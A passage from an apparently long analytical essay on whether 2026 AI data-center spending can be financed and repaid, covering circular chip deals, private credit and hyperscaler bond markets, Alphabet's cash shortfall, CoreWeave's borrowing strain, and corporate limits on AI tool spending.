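On profits, Roberts cited Burry's estimate that the industry would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028. He accepted that the assumed lives of the chips were open to question, but replied that depreciation does not affect operating cash flow, which was about $165 billion at Alphabet in 2025. That is true, but operating cash flow excludes the cost of buying the chips, and a company whose chips go out of date sooner must pay for replacements sooner.

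### Circular deals

The claim about manufactured demand refers to circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products, directly or through other companies. For example, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI rents computing from Oracle, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia. Roberts wrote that analysts had counted more than $800 billion of these deals.

These sales are real, since the chips exist and people use them. But if a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a startup that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and ends up with shares rather than cash. If the startup finds enough paying customers, the shares may be a good investment. If it fails, the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away, and its sales figures made demand look stronger than it was.

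Roberts argued that most of the revenue came from outside the circle. The bank UBS had estimated that Nvidia's deal with OpenAI was worth up to 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue, and he concluded that the other 87% came from customers "buying at arm's length", meaning independent buyers who spend their own money. That doesn't follow, because the 13% covers only one deal. Nvidia had also invested $800 million in Reflection, a developer of open models. Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing that runs on Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Nvidia's investment would cover about five months of those payments. Roberts's 87% includes purchases like these, though the sums are small for Nvidia. It also includes the chips that a cloud company buys with its own cash to serve OpenAI.

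He also wrote that most of the hyperscalers' AI revenue came from businesses and consumers paying for cloud services and software. This is plausible, but he gave no figure.

Alphabet's investment in Anthropic could fund some of Anthropic's spending on Google Cloud, but not most of it. The Standard reported that Alphabet was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years. Even if Alphabet invested the full $40 billion and Anthropic spent all of it on Google Cloud, Anthropic would still need $160 billion from its customers or other investors. The two companies are not dealing at arm's length, however, because Alphabet owns part of Anthropic.

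The SpaceX lease was also partly circular. Alphabet has owned SpaceX shares since 2015, and they were worth $94 billion at the end of June. The lease came days before SpaceX's stock market debut, and Euronews (2026) reported that people expected the lease to raise SpaceX's valuation. It seems to have met a real need for computing, but it also supported the price of shares that produced much of Alphabet's second-quarter profit.

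### The MIT study

Roberts was most dismissive of the claim that the spending would never earn a return. Bears often supported this claim by citing *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, which found that 95% of companies' AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit.

Roberts objected that the failures came from how companies had adopted AI, not from the technology. He said they had built their own tools when they should have bought them, and had used AI for marketing when it would have helped more in the back office. About 90% of workers in the same survey used personal AI tools at work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. He also objected that the study measured the buyers' gains, not the sellers' revenue. Morningstar had estimated that the American AI sector took in about $100 billion from services in 2025, enough to cover the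 cost of running the models.

His second objection is correct, and it shows that customers were paying for AI. But a company that gains nothing from a pilot has little reason to renew it, whoever was at fault, so in the long run the sellers' revenue depends on the buyers' gains. The workers' own use of AI is better evidence that the tools are worth having, although some workers may have used free versions. And $100 billion of revenue is far less than the roughly $410 billion that the four largest spenders put into capex in the same year. Roberts himself called it a "live question" whether revenue would ever cover the cost of training models as well as running them.

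### What Roberts conceded

Roberts was confident about revenue, but he ended the August article close to the bears' position. The fall in free cash flow worried him, and he wrote that spending was "running years ahead of payback" while every hyperscaler built as if the return were already proven. He admitted that AI chips have to pay for themselves much faster than the investments that made Amazon and Microsoft successful in cloud computing. He pointed out that Cisco, which sold equipment for the internet, had real revenue in 2000 and its shares still fell 80%.

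He conceded more in a later article, Real Investment Advice's *AI Bears*, noting that the ten largest companies made up about 43% of the S&P 500, compared with 27% at the height of the dot-com boom. He now called circular financing "a genuine distortion" of demand, and expected depreciation costs to come due between 2027 and 2029 whether or not the revenue arrived. He also overstated one of the bears' points by writing that the MIT study had found no measurable revenue from most pilots, when the finding was about profit.

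Roberts's main defense of the spending in this article was that the builders could survive being wrong. In the late 1990s, WorldCom, Global Crossing and other telecom companies borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable and collapsed when the revenue did not arrive on time. By contrast, he wrote, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were funding about two-thirds of 2026 capital spending with their operating cash flow and equity.

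He described this as a boom "being paid for in cash", which is too generous. The remaining third was mostly debt, and equity can mean selling new shares. Alphabet's operating cash flow slightly exceeded its capex in the first half of 2026, but the company also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies. It raised $49.6 billion by selling shares and about $51 billion by borrowing, net of repayments. Still, Roberts was right that the hyperscalers are much stronger than WorldCom was. If their data centers disappoint, most of the loss will fall on shareholders, and the companies will probably survive. This is a good reason to expect less damage from a bust, but it does not make the data centers more likely to pay for themselves.

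Roberts also argued that the bears were predicting a glut during a shortage, since more than 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction. He conceded that after two or three years of building power plants and transmission lines, the shortage could turn into the oversupply they feared, much as Ott's capital cycle would predict. He called this "a 2028 question, not a 2026 one". Investors who can sell their shares before then may be able to ignore that question, but Alphabet can't do so as easily, because the servers it plans to buy in 2027 will have to earn most of their money in 2028 and later.

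## Whether lenders would keep paying for data centers

Dowd's claim that credit would end the boom fits some borrowers much better than others. The hyperscalers borrow as whole companies, so Alphabet can repay its bondholders from search profits as well as data center revenue. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave own little besides chips, buildings and rental contracts, and they borrow against those. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise much of their money by selling shares and rent most of their computing, so other companies owe much of the debt that paid for the machines they use.

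If lenders withdrew, hyperscalers could pay for data centers with their own cash for a while, but neoclouds might have to stop building within months. AI developers would be affected when the companies they rent computing capacity from could no longer supply it.

### Where "up to 50%" came from

Dowd's figure for private credit goes back to a Morgan Stanley forecast from July 2025. *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025) covered who would pay for the world's data centers from 2025 through 2028. It put the expected cost of the buildings and hardware at $2.9 trillion, not counting power plants.

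| Source of money, 2025–2028 | $bn |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash flow | 1,400 |
| Private credit | 800 |
| Private equity, venture capital and governments' investment funds | 350 |
| Bonds issued by large technology companies | 200 |
| Securities backed by data centers and their rents | 150 |

The financing gap is the sum of the rows below the first, or $1.5 trillion. Private credit was expected to fill 53% of it, so Dowd's "up to 50%" is close, if slightly low. But that amount is only 28% of the total cost, and the strategists, who were describing an opportunity for lenders, wrote that they did "not expect a financing bottleneck".

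Patkar and colleagues estimated such a large share for private credit because they expected technology companies to sell few bonds. They thought the companies would rather lease data centers from developers, even though leasing usually cost between the high single digits and more than 10%, and the companies could easily have borrowed more at about 5%. The developers would then borrow from private funds.

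Bond sales exceeded this part of the forecast within a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold roughly $108 billion of bonds in 2025 and another $194 billion by 7 July 2026, according to Murugaboopathy (2026) of Reuters. That is about $300 billion in eighteen months, compared with the $200 billion that Morgan Stanley had forecast for four years.

By the time Dowd used the estimate, the bond market was already supplying some of the financing he attributed to private credit. The $800 billion works out to $200 billion a year. If private funds had stopped lending, hyperscalers could have replaced some but not all of that money by borrowing in their own names and building data centers they had planned to lease. The developers and neoclouds that depended on those funds would have been in serious trouble.

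### Whether private credit had "effectively paused"

Dowd wrote that withdrawals were surging and the industry was "effectively paused", without giving a figure for either. Investors were indeed withdrawing money. *A Private Credit Veteran Warns 'A Canary in the Coal Mine Is Coming'* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in late June that Morgan Stanley had capped withdrawals from its $7 billion private credit fund at 5%, and that Apollo, one of the largest private lenders, was again limiting withdrawals from its biggest fund of this kind. In its July assessment, the Bank of England was still worried about risky private lending and added heavy borrowing by AI companies to its list of dangers, Milliken and Seers reported for Reuters.

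A fund that caps withdrawals can still make loans. If the fund pays out 5 percent of its $7 billion, or $350 million, while borrowers repay $500 million of old loans, it has $150 million left to lend. The cap also keeps it from having to sell loans in a hurry. Lending suffers later and more gradually, because people hesitate to put money into a fund that may not give it back, and without new money the fund can lend only what its borrowers repay.

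Funds sold to wealthy individuals are also only one part of the private market. Insurers, pension funds and governments commit money for years at a time and can't ask for it back each quarter. Infrastructure funds raised a record $221 billion in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026). Amanda Lynam, the bank's head of credit strategy research, estimated that private funds of all kinds had raised $4.5 trillion that they had not yet invested. Only part of that was for lending, and even less was for data centers, but a total that large would be unusual if the industry had paused.

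Lenders' terms also suggest that the market had too much money in it. Wellington, a large asset manager, thought most data center debt was unattractive because lenders were charging a margin over the benchmark rate at least two percentage points lower than four or five years earlier. They were also lending 90% of an asset's value, up from 60%, according to debtserious's summary of a Bloomberg report, published in *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*.

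It also makes one of Dowd's questions more pressing: what would happen to chips that lenders repossess? With a 60% loan, the collateral can lose 40% of its value before the lender is exposed, but with a 90% loan it can lose only 10%, which can happen to an AI chip in a few months. The lender then depends almost entirely on the rent arriving and paying down the loan faster than the chips lose value.

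"Effectively paused" was therefore wrong for the industry as a whole, though a fair exaggeration for some funds sold to individuals. New lending by private funds may well have slowed that summer. But much of this lending goes unreported, and most funds that publish accounts do so quarterly, so Dowd could hardly have measured a pause in July.

### What Goldman's credit desk said in July

Dowd also wrote that Goldman Sachs's credit desk had "recently highlighted" creditors reassessing their exposure. This claim was better supported, although the desk was mainly talking about public bonds.

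As late as 17 June, Max Lukianchikov of Goldman Sachs called demand for AI debt "staggering" and said that credit spreads, the extra yield that bonds pay over government bonds of similar length, were at all-time lows. He thought buyers were looking at the overall yield, which was high because government bonds paid a lot, and not at the risk.

Within weeks, though, Jeffrey Papai, who trades highly rated bonds at Goldman, wrote that the market was struggling to absorb $75 billion of AI-related bonds issued in a month, Wallstreetcn reported. The spread on Goldman's basket of AI bonds had widened by 22 basis points in a week. Papai's most worrying remark was that $25 billion of new bonds was now enough to strain the market, when it had once taken more than $75 billion. Brian Garrett, who runs derivatives trading at Goldman, said the credit desk was describing "carnage" while the S&P 500 was barely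 moving.

Amazon's surprise $25 billion bond sale on 7 July drew orders for 2.5 times the bonds on offer, down from 3.2 times in March, and the company had to pay an extra 18 to 21 basis points on the longest bonds, Fortune (2026) reported. A week later, Fortune (2026) cited a finding by Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, that orders for hyperscalers' bonds overall had dropped from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July.

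By these numbers, bond buyers were reluctant, but the market was far from closed. Even if Amazon had paid an extra 20 basis points on the whole $25 billion, it would have cost $50 million a year, and Amazon was planning to spend about $200 billion on capex. Murugaboopathy reported that Goldman then expected the five hyperscalers to sell roughly $250 billion of bonds in 2026. An extra percentage point on that much debt would cost them $2.5 billion a year, while analysts expected them to earn $506 billion. Financing for hyperscalers was nowhere near the "prohibitively costly" level that Dowd warned it could reach.

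The amount of debt that investors will buy is the harder constraint. In a conversation that Goldman Sachs (2026) recorded on 3 August, Zach Ablon, who heads its credit sales desk, said that in the first quarter about 15 insurance companies would each order $50 million or more of 30-year bonds in a large AI deal. By the end of the second quarter, he said, only about half as many did. Ablon said that some of these buyers were "clearly losing their appetite" because of poor performance and limits on how much of any one company's debt they may hold.

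A shareholder in Amazon gains if AI succeeds beyond expectations, but a bondholder gets the same interest either way. When the next sale has to offer 20 basis points more, the price of existing 30-year bonds falls by roughly 3%, which wipes out several years of the extra yield. Many of the same institutions also already owned a lot of technology shares. Continuum Economics' *AI Optimism and Credit Markets?* suggested that it would be a bad sign if lenders began buying only short and medium-term bonds from some issuers, and Ablon's order books were tilted toward those maturities.

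Lynam calculated two limits on hyperscaler debt. The five companies could add about $2 trillion before owing more than a highly rated company safely can. But investors also prefer not to hold too much of any one company's debt. The three biggest issuers in the American market are banks, and none has more than $175 billion of bonds in the main index. If each hyperscaler borrowed up to the banks' level, the five would add only about $510 billion in total.

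If the companies issued the $400 billion of bonds that Goldman then forecast for 2027, that room would last a little over a year, or somewhat longer because they also borrow in euros, pounds, yen and other currencies. Lynam still said twice that the team was "not concerned about access to capital". The team expected borrowers to turn to private funds and foreign markets, and lenders to argue more about price. Goldman earns fees from arranging such deals, so its reassurance deserves less weight than its traders' complaints, which were not good for its business.

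Like Dowd, Ablon would be watching for capex growth to slow. But he thought a slowdown could make the hyperscalers' bonds rally, since the companies would need to sell fewer of them. This is a problem for the idea that credit always ends a spending boom. If hyperscalers respond to expensive credit by borrowing less for a few months, credit gets cheaper and they can increase their borrowing again.

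### How Alphabet could cover its gap

Alphabet's July guidance implied about $60 billion of capital spending a quarter for the rest of 2026. If operating cash flow stayed at the second quarter's $39.1 billion, capital spending would exceed it by roughly $21 billion a quarter, or $41 billion over the half-year.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capex ($bn) | Shortfall ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
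| Q2 2026, actual | 39.1 | 44.9 | 5.9 |
| Q3 and Q4, each, as July's guidance implied | 39.1 | about 60 | about 21 |
| Q3 2026, actual | 42.3 | 51.4 | 9.1 |
| Q4 2026, what July's guidance left | 42.3 | 63–73 | 21–31 |

The third quarter was easier than expected because Alphabet spent less than an even split between the last two quarters would suggest. To reach the range it gave in July, it would then have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. That would exceed its cash flow for the quarter by $21–31 billion if cash flow didn't change.

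Alphabet could first draw on its $242.5 billion of cash and securities, or roughly $160 billion without the SpaceX stock it could not yet freely sell. At $21 billion a quarter, the $160 billion would last almost two years without new loans. It would run out sooner because Alphabet planned to spend significantly more in 2027 and owed $29.1 billion for equipment it had already received.

The second concern was borrowing. Alphabet, which used to have almost no long-term debt, had about $98 billion of it by the end of June, several times as much as a year before. But at 5%, the interest would be about $4.9 billion a year, and Alphabet made $40.8 billion of operating profit in the second quarter alone.

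Alphabet had also sold $49.6 billion of shares in the first half of the year. It doesn't have to repay that money or pay interest on it, but existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the company. A year earlier, Alphabet had still been buying back its stock.

The share sale and net borrowing together raised about $100 billion in six months, more than twice the shortfall that the guidance implied for the rest of the year. After acquisitions and stakes in private companies, roughly $45 billion of that was left, just about enough to cover the shortfall if dividends are not counted.

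So lenders could not have stopped Alphabet from building in 2026, because it had already raised the money it needed and had a large reserve as well. A closed bond market could have forced it to choose in 2027 between running down the reserve, selling more shares at a lower price, and building less. The other hyperscalers were less able to manage without lenders, and Oracle was the least able. By late July, insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds against default for a year cost about $212,000, a record, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Assuming bondholders would recover 40% after a default, that price corresponds to a chance of default of about 3.5% a year. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers of insurance want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for the expected loss.

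### Promises that do not yet count as debt

Besides their bonds, these companies have off-balance-sheet commitments, which are payments they have promised to make but don't yet have to record as debt. Most of the large ones are leases on data centers that are still under construction.

Suppose a company has signed a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, starting in 2028. It has promised $15 billion, but in 2026 the commitment doesn't appear on its balance sheet and is usually mentioned only in the notes to its accounts. When the building opens, the company records what the remaining payments are worth at that point, which is about $10.4 billion at an interest rate of 5%.

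ZeroHedge ran its own articles on these hidden liabilities in June and August, before and after Dowd's piece. In July, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted about $1.65 trillion of "hidden debts" at the major hyperscalers. Axios described these as off-balance-sheet obligations, often lease commitments.

In late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments at the five hyperscalers. The total covers data centers, equipment and energy as well as leases of up to 30 years, and it includes some items unrelated to AI. A count like that includes orders for servers, which few people would call debt before the servers arrive, so the total doesn't mean that hidden debt had nearly doubled in three months.

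Adding either total to the capex forecasts would count some spending twice. If Alphabet orders $10 billion of chips for delivery in 2027, the order is a commitment now and becomes capex when Alphabet pays for it. The commitments fall due over periods ranging from a few months for some equipment to decades for a lease. Spread evenly over ten years, $3 trillion would be $300 billion a year for the five companies combined, which is manageable if AI revenue keeps growing but very difficult otherwise.

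These lease commitments make it harder for the hyperscalers to slow down, since a company can postpone building its own data center but has to pay rent on one it has leased. They also support a great deal of borrowing by developers. A developer with a signed 15-year lease from Microsoft can borrow most of the cost of construction because the lender is counting on Microsoft to pay the rent.

Moody's, the credit rating agency, judged in July that credit measures were "still very strong" for most of these companies but that the structure of their balance sheets was shifting, Axios reported. That seems about right. Few serious observers expected Microsoft or Alphabet to miss rent payments, but it was unclear how lenders would treat a data center whose tenant didn't have reserves like theirs.

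### CoreWeave and the $500 billion lending plan

Octus, a credit news service, reported on 28 July that CoreWeave was struggling to borrow $2.6 billion for a data center. The loan was to be repaid from the rents of companies that had either a low credit rating or none. CoreWeave had to raise the interest rate to 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark and offer the loan at 96 to 97 cents on the dollar, so it would receive $78–104 million less than it would have to repay in principal. Less than a week earlier, Galaxy Digital had sold $3.5 billion of bonds at 10% for a data center that it had leased entirely to CoreWeave.

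Lenders wanted to be paid much more for such risks, and Dowd's description fits these borrowers far better than it fits Alphabet. Galaxy was still able to borrow its $3.5 billion.

In August, Nvidia and six financial firms announced a plan to raise $500 billion for Nvidia's customers. The six were Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Nvidia would introduce each customer to one of the firms, which would decide whether to lend. *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*, a post on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, collected the companies' statements about the plan.

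Their joint release mentioned only "memorandums of understanding" to create pools of capital. Such memorandums don't usually oblige anyone to lend, so the $500 billion was a target. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the lenders would "independently underwrite" the projects, meaning they would judge the risks for themselves. David Solomon, who runs Goldman Sachs, welcomed the chance "to create a market for credit backed by NVIDIA compute". Larry Fink of BlackRock told CNBC, "We need to raise this money as fast as possible."

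IEEE ComSoc took the plan as a warning, arguing that lenders would not need a special consortium if the projects had proven cash flows and lasting collateral. The post relied on an AI tool for its analysis, but the argument has some merit. Nvidia itself said that customers had been struggling to finance chips and data centers, and the effort to create a market for this financing suggests that one was not already working.

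The plan is just as hard to reconcile with Dowd's claim that private credit had paused. Apollo limited withdrawals from a fund in June but promised in August to lend huge sums for AI chips. If private credit had paused, its largest firms would not have been competing to put more money into AI. Most likely, they had plenty of money from insurers and other long-term investors but lacked a standard way to lend it against chips. Mortgage lenders once solved a similar problem by pooling loans into bonds. Fink made that comparison himself, though mortgage bonds suffered heavy losses in 2008.

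So both readings are partly right. Money was available, but Nvidia's weaker customers could not get it through ordinary channels at a price they could afford. Under the plan, Nvidia also helps arrange the loans that pay for its own chips, which is similar to the circular deals that worried the bears. How worrying this is depends on who loses if a borrower defaults, which the August announcement did not settle. If the six firms bear the whole loss, they have a strong reason to refuse bad projects. If Nvidia has promised to share it, some of its sales are in effect loans to its own customers.

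AI developers were also starting to borrow in this way. By mid-October, about $150 billion of loans and bonds to pay for chips were in preparation or already on sale, according to 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！1500億美元融資潮恐衝擊信用債市* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a note by Papai. The deals included financing for chips that Broadcom was supplying for Anthropic and OpenAI. A lender to one of these projects is betting that the developer will keep paying for its computing. Dowd had predicted that cheap Chinese models would make it more expensive for the two companies to borrow, and one would expect to see that increase in these deals.

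### The strain in October

Companies around the world issued $23 billion of new AI debt in September, down from $113 billion in June, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking*. In October, yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% and its shares fell 15.5% before recovering. About $18 billion of bank loans for a data center campus built for Oracle fell to levels traders consider stressed. Firmus, an AI cloud company backed by Nvidia, shelved its stock market listing. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, confirmed that his bank was tightening its lending.

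This was the closest events came to Dowd's description. On $1 billion of chips bought with 90% debt, interest costs $90 million a year at 10% and $135 million at 15%. Depreciation over six years adds $167 million a year. The higher rate raises the yearly cost of owning the chips by about 18%, excluding electricity, and a neocloud that priced its rental contracts on the old cost can't pass the increase on to its customers.

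The 15% yield was what a new buyer could earn on CoreWeave's old bonds after their price had fallen, not the rate CoreWeave was paying on all its debt. In *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026), the strategist Dan Greenhaus of Solus noted that the selling had concentrated on CoreWeave's unsecured debt, which is not backed by any particular asset. Huang told Bloomberg that CoreWeave's cost of capital was "actually decreasing". That could be true of new loans secured on chips and good contracts, but Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia owned part of CoreWeave. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that its contracts were more than enough to cover its debts.

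Interest rates explain some of the strain. The Federal Reserve was raising rates again, and Ma reported that bond yields had reached their highest level in more than 20 years. Greenhaus expected that as rates rose, investors would question the most speculative parts of the build-out first. He said he didn't know whether this was the breaking point or whether it would take another quarter or half a point. His theory is more modest than Dowd's, and I think it is better, because tighter credit would cut back the weakest projects first.

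Mills saw September's drop as a sign of severe fatigue among lenders. Morgan Stanley called it a pause, Gao (高) reported in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. The bank gave three reasons: companies had borrowed early in the year, local politics and permits were holding up new data centers, and the jump in interest rates was forcing some projects to renegotiate their terms. It denied that capital was short, but its third reason is a credit problem for borrowers who can't afford the new terms.

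The rest of the bond market was calm. Between mid-August and mid-October, the average spread on highly rated American bonds widened by one basis point, and investors kept putting money into bond funds. Papai thought the market was calm because the big AI borrowers had stopped selling bonds, 鉅亨網 reported. He had called this lull the eye of the storm in a September note that Bu described, and he expected hyperscalers and chipmakers to sell about $340 billion of bonds in 2027, about 40% more than in 2026.

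According to the same note, only about $45 billion of these companies' bonds would fall due in 2027 and 2028 combined. Papai saw this as bad for the market, because investors would get little money back to spend on new bonds. But it strongly protects the companies, since the borrowers that fail in credit crises are usually those that must replace old loans and can't. A hyperscaler shut out of the bond market would have to build less, but it would have very little to repay.

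### The bonds of early November

Heavy bond sales resumed sooner than Papai had expected. Wallstreetcn reported that the five hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in five deals over about a week around the start of November, bringing their total for the year to $296 billion. Microsoft raised more than $25 billion in its first dollar bond sale since 2017, less than a day after Goldman had judged that the company would not need to borrow that quarter.

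For the strongest borrowers, Morgan Stanley was right about September. They had chosen to stop selling bonds, and they found buyers when they returned. But in November buyers demanded that new AI bonds yield about 18 basis points more than the same company's existing debt, compared with an average of 8 since early 2025 and less than 7 for borrowers outside AI. By the close on 4 November, the average spread on highly rated dollar bonds was within 4 basis points of its March high. After technology shares fell sharply the next day, Goldman warned that spreads were more likely to widen than to narrow over the following weeks.

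Goldman gave two reasons for the rush. Some companies were borrowing early for 2027 because they knew the market might not always be open to them. The second reason, which matters more for Dowd's argument, was that the five hyperscalers together spent more on capex in the third quarter than their operations brought in. When Dowd wrote in July, this was true of Alphabet but not yet of the group.

The year's bond sales were equal to 36% of the five companies' capex for 2026, up from 27% in 2025. Those figures imply capex of about $820 billion. If nobody had bought the bonds, the companies could still have spent around $525 billion without drawing on their reserves or selling more shares, compared with $412 billion in 2025. Capex would then have grown by about a quarter instead of roughly doubling, which would have badly hurt chipmakers that had planned for the doubling.

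## Whether customers would pay enough for AI

Lenders can finance a data center years before it earns anything, but repaying them depends on revenue from customers. In July, Dowd wrote that customers were already cutting back and that cheap Chinese models were pushing prices down.

Whether customers would pay enough for AI depended more on companies than on individuals. LPL Financial noted that about 900 million people used OpenAI's ChatGPT every week in 2026, but only about 50 million paid for it. OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year in February. Kitson reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that most of the company's revenue came from businesses. If that was already true in February, individuals were paying less than $12.5 billion a year, or under $14 for each weekly user.

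### Companies that limited their AI spending

Uber is the best-documented case. It ranked its teams by how much AI they used, and by April it had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, said he could not yet connect the rising use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with more useful features for Uber's customers. By June, Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026).

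Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also limiting employees' use of AI, and that Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard like Uber's. According to 张, in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*, Amazon had found employees wasting computing power just to rise in the ranking. People called this habit "tokenmaxxing".

Some of the spending that companies cut never reflected lasting demand. An employee who leaves an AI agent running overnight to climb a leaderboard adds to Anthropic's revenue that month, but no sensible employer will keep paying for it.

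The limits were also generous. Uber's $1,500 a month is fifty times the $30 that Microsoft charged for its 365 Copilot assistant. In *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026), Landymore cited Ramp AI Index research showing that the heaviest business users were spending around $7,500 per employee per month. In November, Blake reported in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (2026) that Apple had cut some engineers' allowance from $300 to $200 a day. Blake's article appeared on a small news site and deserves less weight than Bloomberg's. The reduced allowance would still come to about $4,200 in a month of 21 working days. 张 reported in June that the data software company Databricks still set no limit on its engineers' AI budgets.

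Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reported that by late August Uber's weekly requests to AI agents had risen 9.4 times since February, while its total AI spending had been stable since April. Agents were submitting more than 70% of Uber's code changes. Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models, capped the length of each session, and showed engineers the running cost as they worked. It also kept a session's text in temporary storage for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often paused for more than five minutes. On the same model, 1,000 requests cost nearly 34% less than in April.

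These figures are less dramatic than they look because they start in different months. If spending is flat, a 34% lower cost per request allows about 50% more requests. Cheaper models would allow more still, but much of the ninefold increase probably came between February and April, when Uber was using up its budget.

Uber's experience contradicts Dowd's claim that the people meant to use AI were "slowing down", but it supports a more important part of his argument. If every customer did what Uber did, use would rise sharply while AI developers' revenue stayed flat, and the plans for new data centers assume that revenue will multiply. Revenue growth would have to come from companies that had not yet reached Uber's level of spending. There may be plenty, since Pichai said in July that many of the chief executives he talked to had barely started using AI.

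The limits that companies had imposed by June don't seem to have hurt the industry's total sales by the autumn. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter. Anthropic, which sells one of the tools that Uber limited, had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by August, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

### What Alex Karp said

Dowd relied on Alex Karp for evidence that customers were angry. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and large companies. He went on CNBC on 1 July to discuss Palantir's deal with Nvidia but spent about twenty minutes attacking the AI industry, as Farrell described in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (2026). He said his customers were "livid" about "paying for tokens that create no value" while handing over their data to the AI developers.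 He called the high prices a "wealth tax" on business.

Dowd did not mention that Palantir sells a remedy. The day before the interview, the company posted nine points on "AI sovereignty", telling institutions to keep control of their data and models and to stop tokenmaxxing. In *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto takes aim at the labs*, Constantin (2026) called this a sales pitch against developers that charge by the token. According to Roush (2026), in *El multimillonario de Palantir califica la industria de la IA*, Karp said Palantir had designed the Nvidia deal to ease his customers' worries. The following week, Palantir published a white paper with 15 steps for guarding against AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI* (2026).

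Karp also probably hears more complaints than most people, because a company that is happy with what it buys from Anthropic has less reason to call Palantir.

The complaint could still be true. Macdonald, who had no rival product to sell, had made a similar but milder complaint about Uber in May. He could not trace the benefit of the spending, whereas Karp said there was none. The MIT study that found no measurable effect on profit from most AI pilots is closer to Macdonald's position, because a benefit can be real but too small or scattered to show up in a company's accounts.

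### Whether charging by the token is a confession

Dowd took the way AI developers charge as evidence that AI does not produce lasting gains. "Token pricing itself is the confession," he wrote. If AI did produce such gains, he argued, developers would charge for the value they created or take a share of the customer's business instead of charging by the amount of computing used.

Many valuable things are sold by the unit, and the price of a unit is a poor measure of how much the buyer gains, because it depends largely on what the unit costs to supply and how many others can supply it. A factory might spend $1 million on electricity to make $50 million of goods. It could make nothing without power, but if its supplier tried to charge $40 million, the factory would switch to a rival or generate its own. Similarly, cloud companies sell storage by the gigabyte even when a customer's whole business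 depends on the files.

Metering also protects the seller from losses on its heaviest users. Suppose a seller charges each user $30 a month and the typical user costs it $10 in computing. A programmer who uses $500 of computing a month would wipe out the profit from more than twenty typical users. That figure is realistic, since 张 reported that some Microsoft engineers used $500 to $2,000 of Claude Code a month. By June, Anthropic and Microsoft were selling products that combined a fee per user with a charge for usage.

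Dowd's argument would have been better if it had been about risk. If an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, the customer pays an average of $4 for each finished task. A developer that trusted its product might offer to charge only for finished tasks and pay for the failures itself. Reluctance to do this would be some evidence that the product was unreliable, although it could also reflect the difficulty of agreeing with customers on what counts as finished.

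The comparison with electricity suggests that customers may benefit from AI more than shareholders do. A power company cannot charge a factory for most of the value that electricity creates, and AI developers may end up in the same position. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in June that companies should be able to swap one AI model for another like any commodity, according to 张. If that happens, AI could be worth a great deal to companies like Uber but earn little for its developers, a possibility that also worried Krugman.

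### How much of the demand came from OpenAI and Anthropic

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the AI industry's harshest critics, doubted in *The AI Demand Bubble* that there were enough customers. Soon after the July results, he argued that most of the AI revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google came from two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which could pay only because investors kept giving them money. He relied on bank analysts' estimates because the cloud companies do not publish these figures.

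| Cloud business | Source of estimate | The two developers' share of AI revenue | Their share of all the business's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Barclays | 73% in 2026 | – |
| Amazon Web Services | UBS | 59% in 2026 | – |
| Google Cloud | UBS | – | 28% in 2026, 49% in 2027 |
| Microsoft Azure | Wells Fargo | 70% or more | 23% in fiscal 2026, 35% in fiscal 2027 |

Microsoft's fiscal years end in June.

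The estimates support much of his case, especially for Google. Analysts expected Google Cloud's revenue to rise from $105.9 billion in 2026 to $173.8 billion in 2027. Based on UBS's percentages, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay about $30 billion of the 2026 total and $85 billion of the 2027 total, accounting for roughly four-fifths of the growth. Revenue from all other customers would grow by about 16%, which is respectable but would hardly justify doubling capex.

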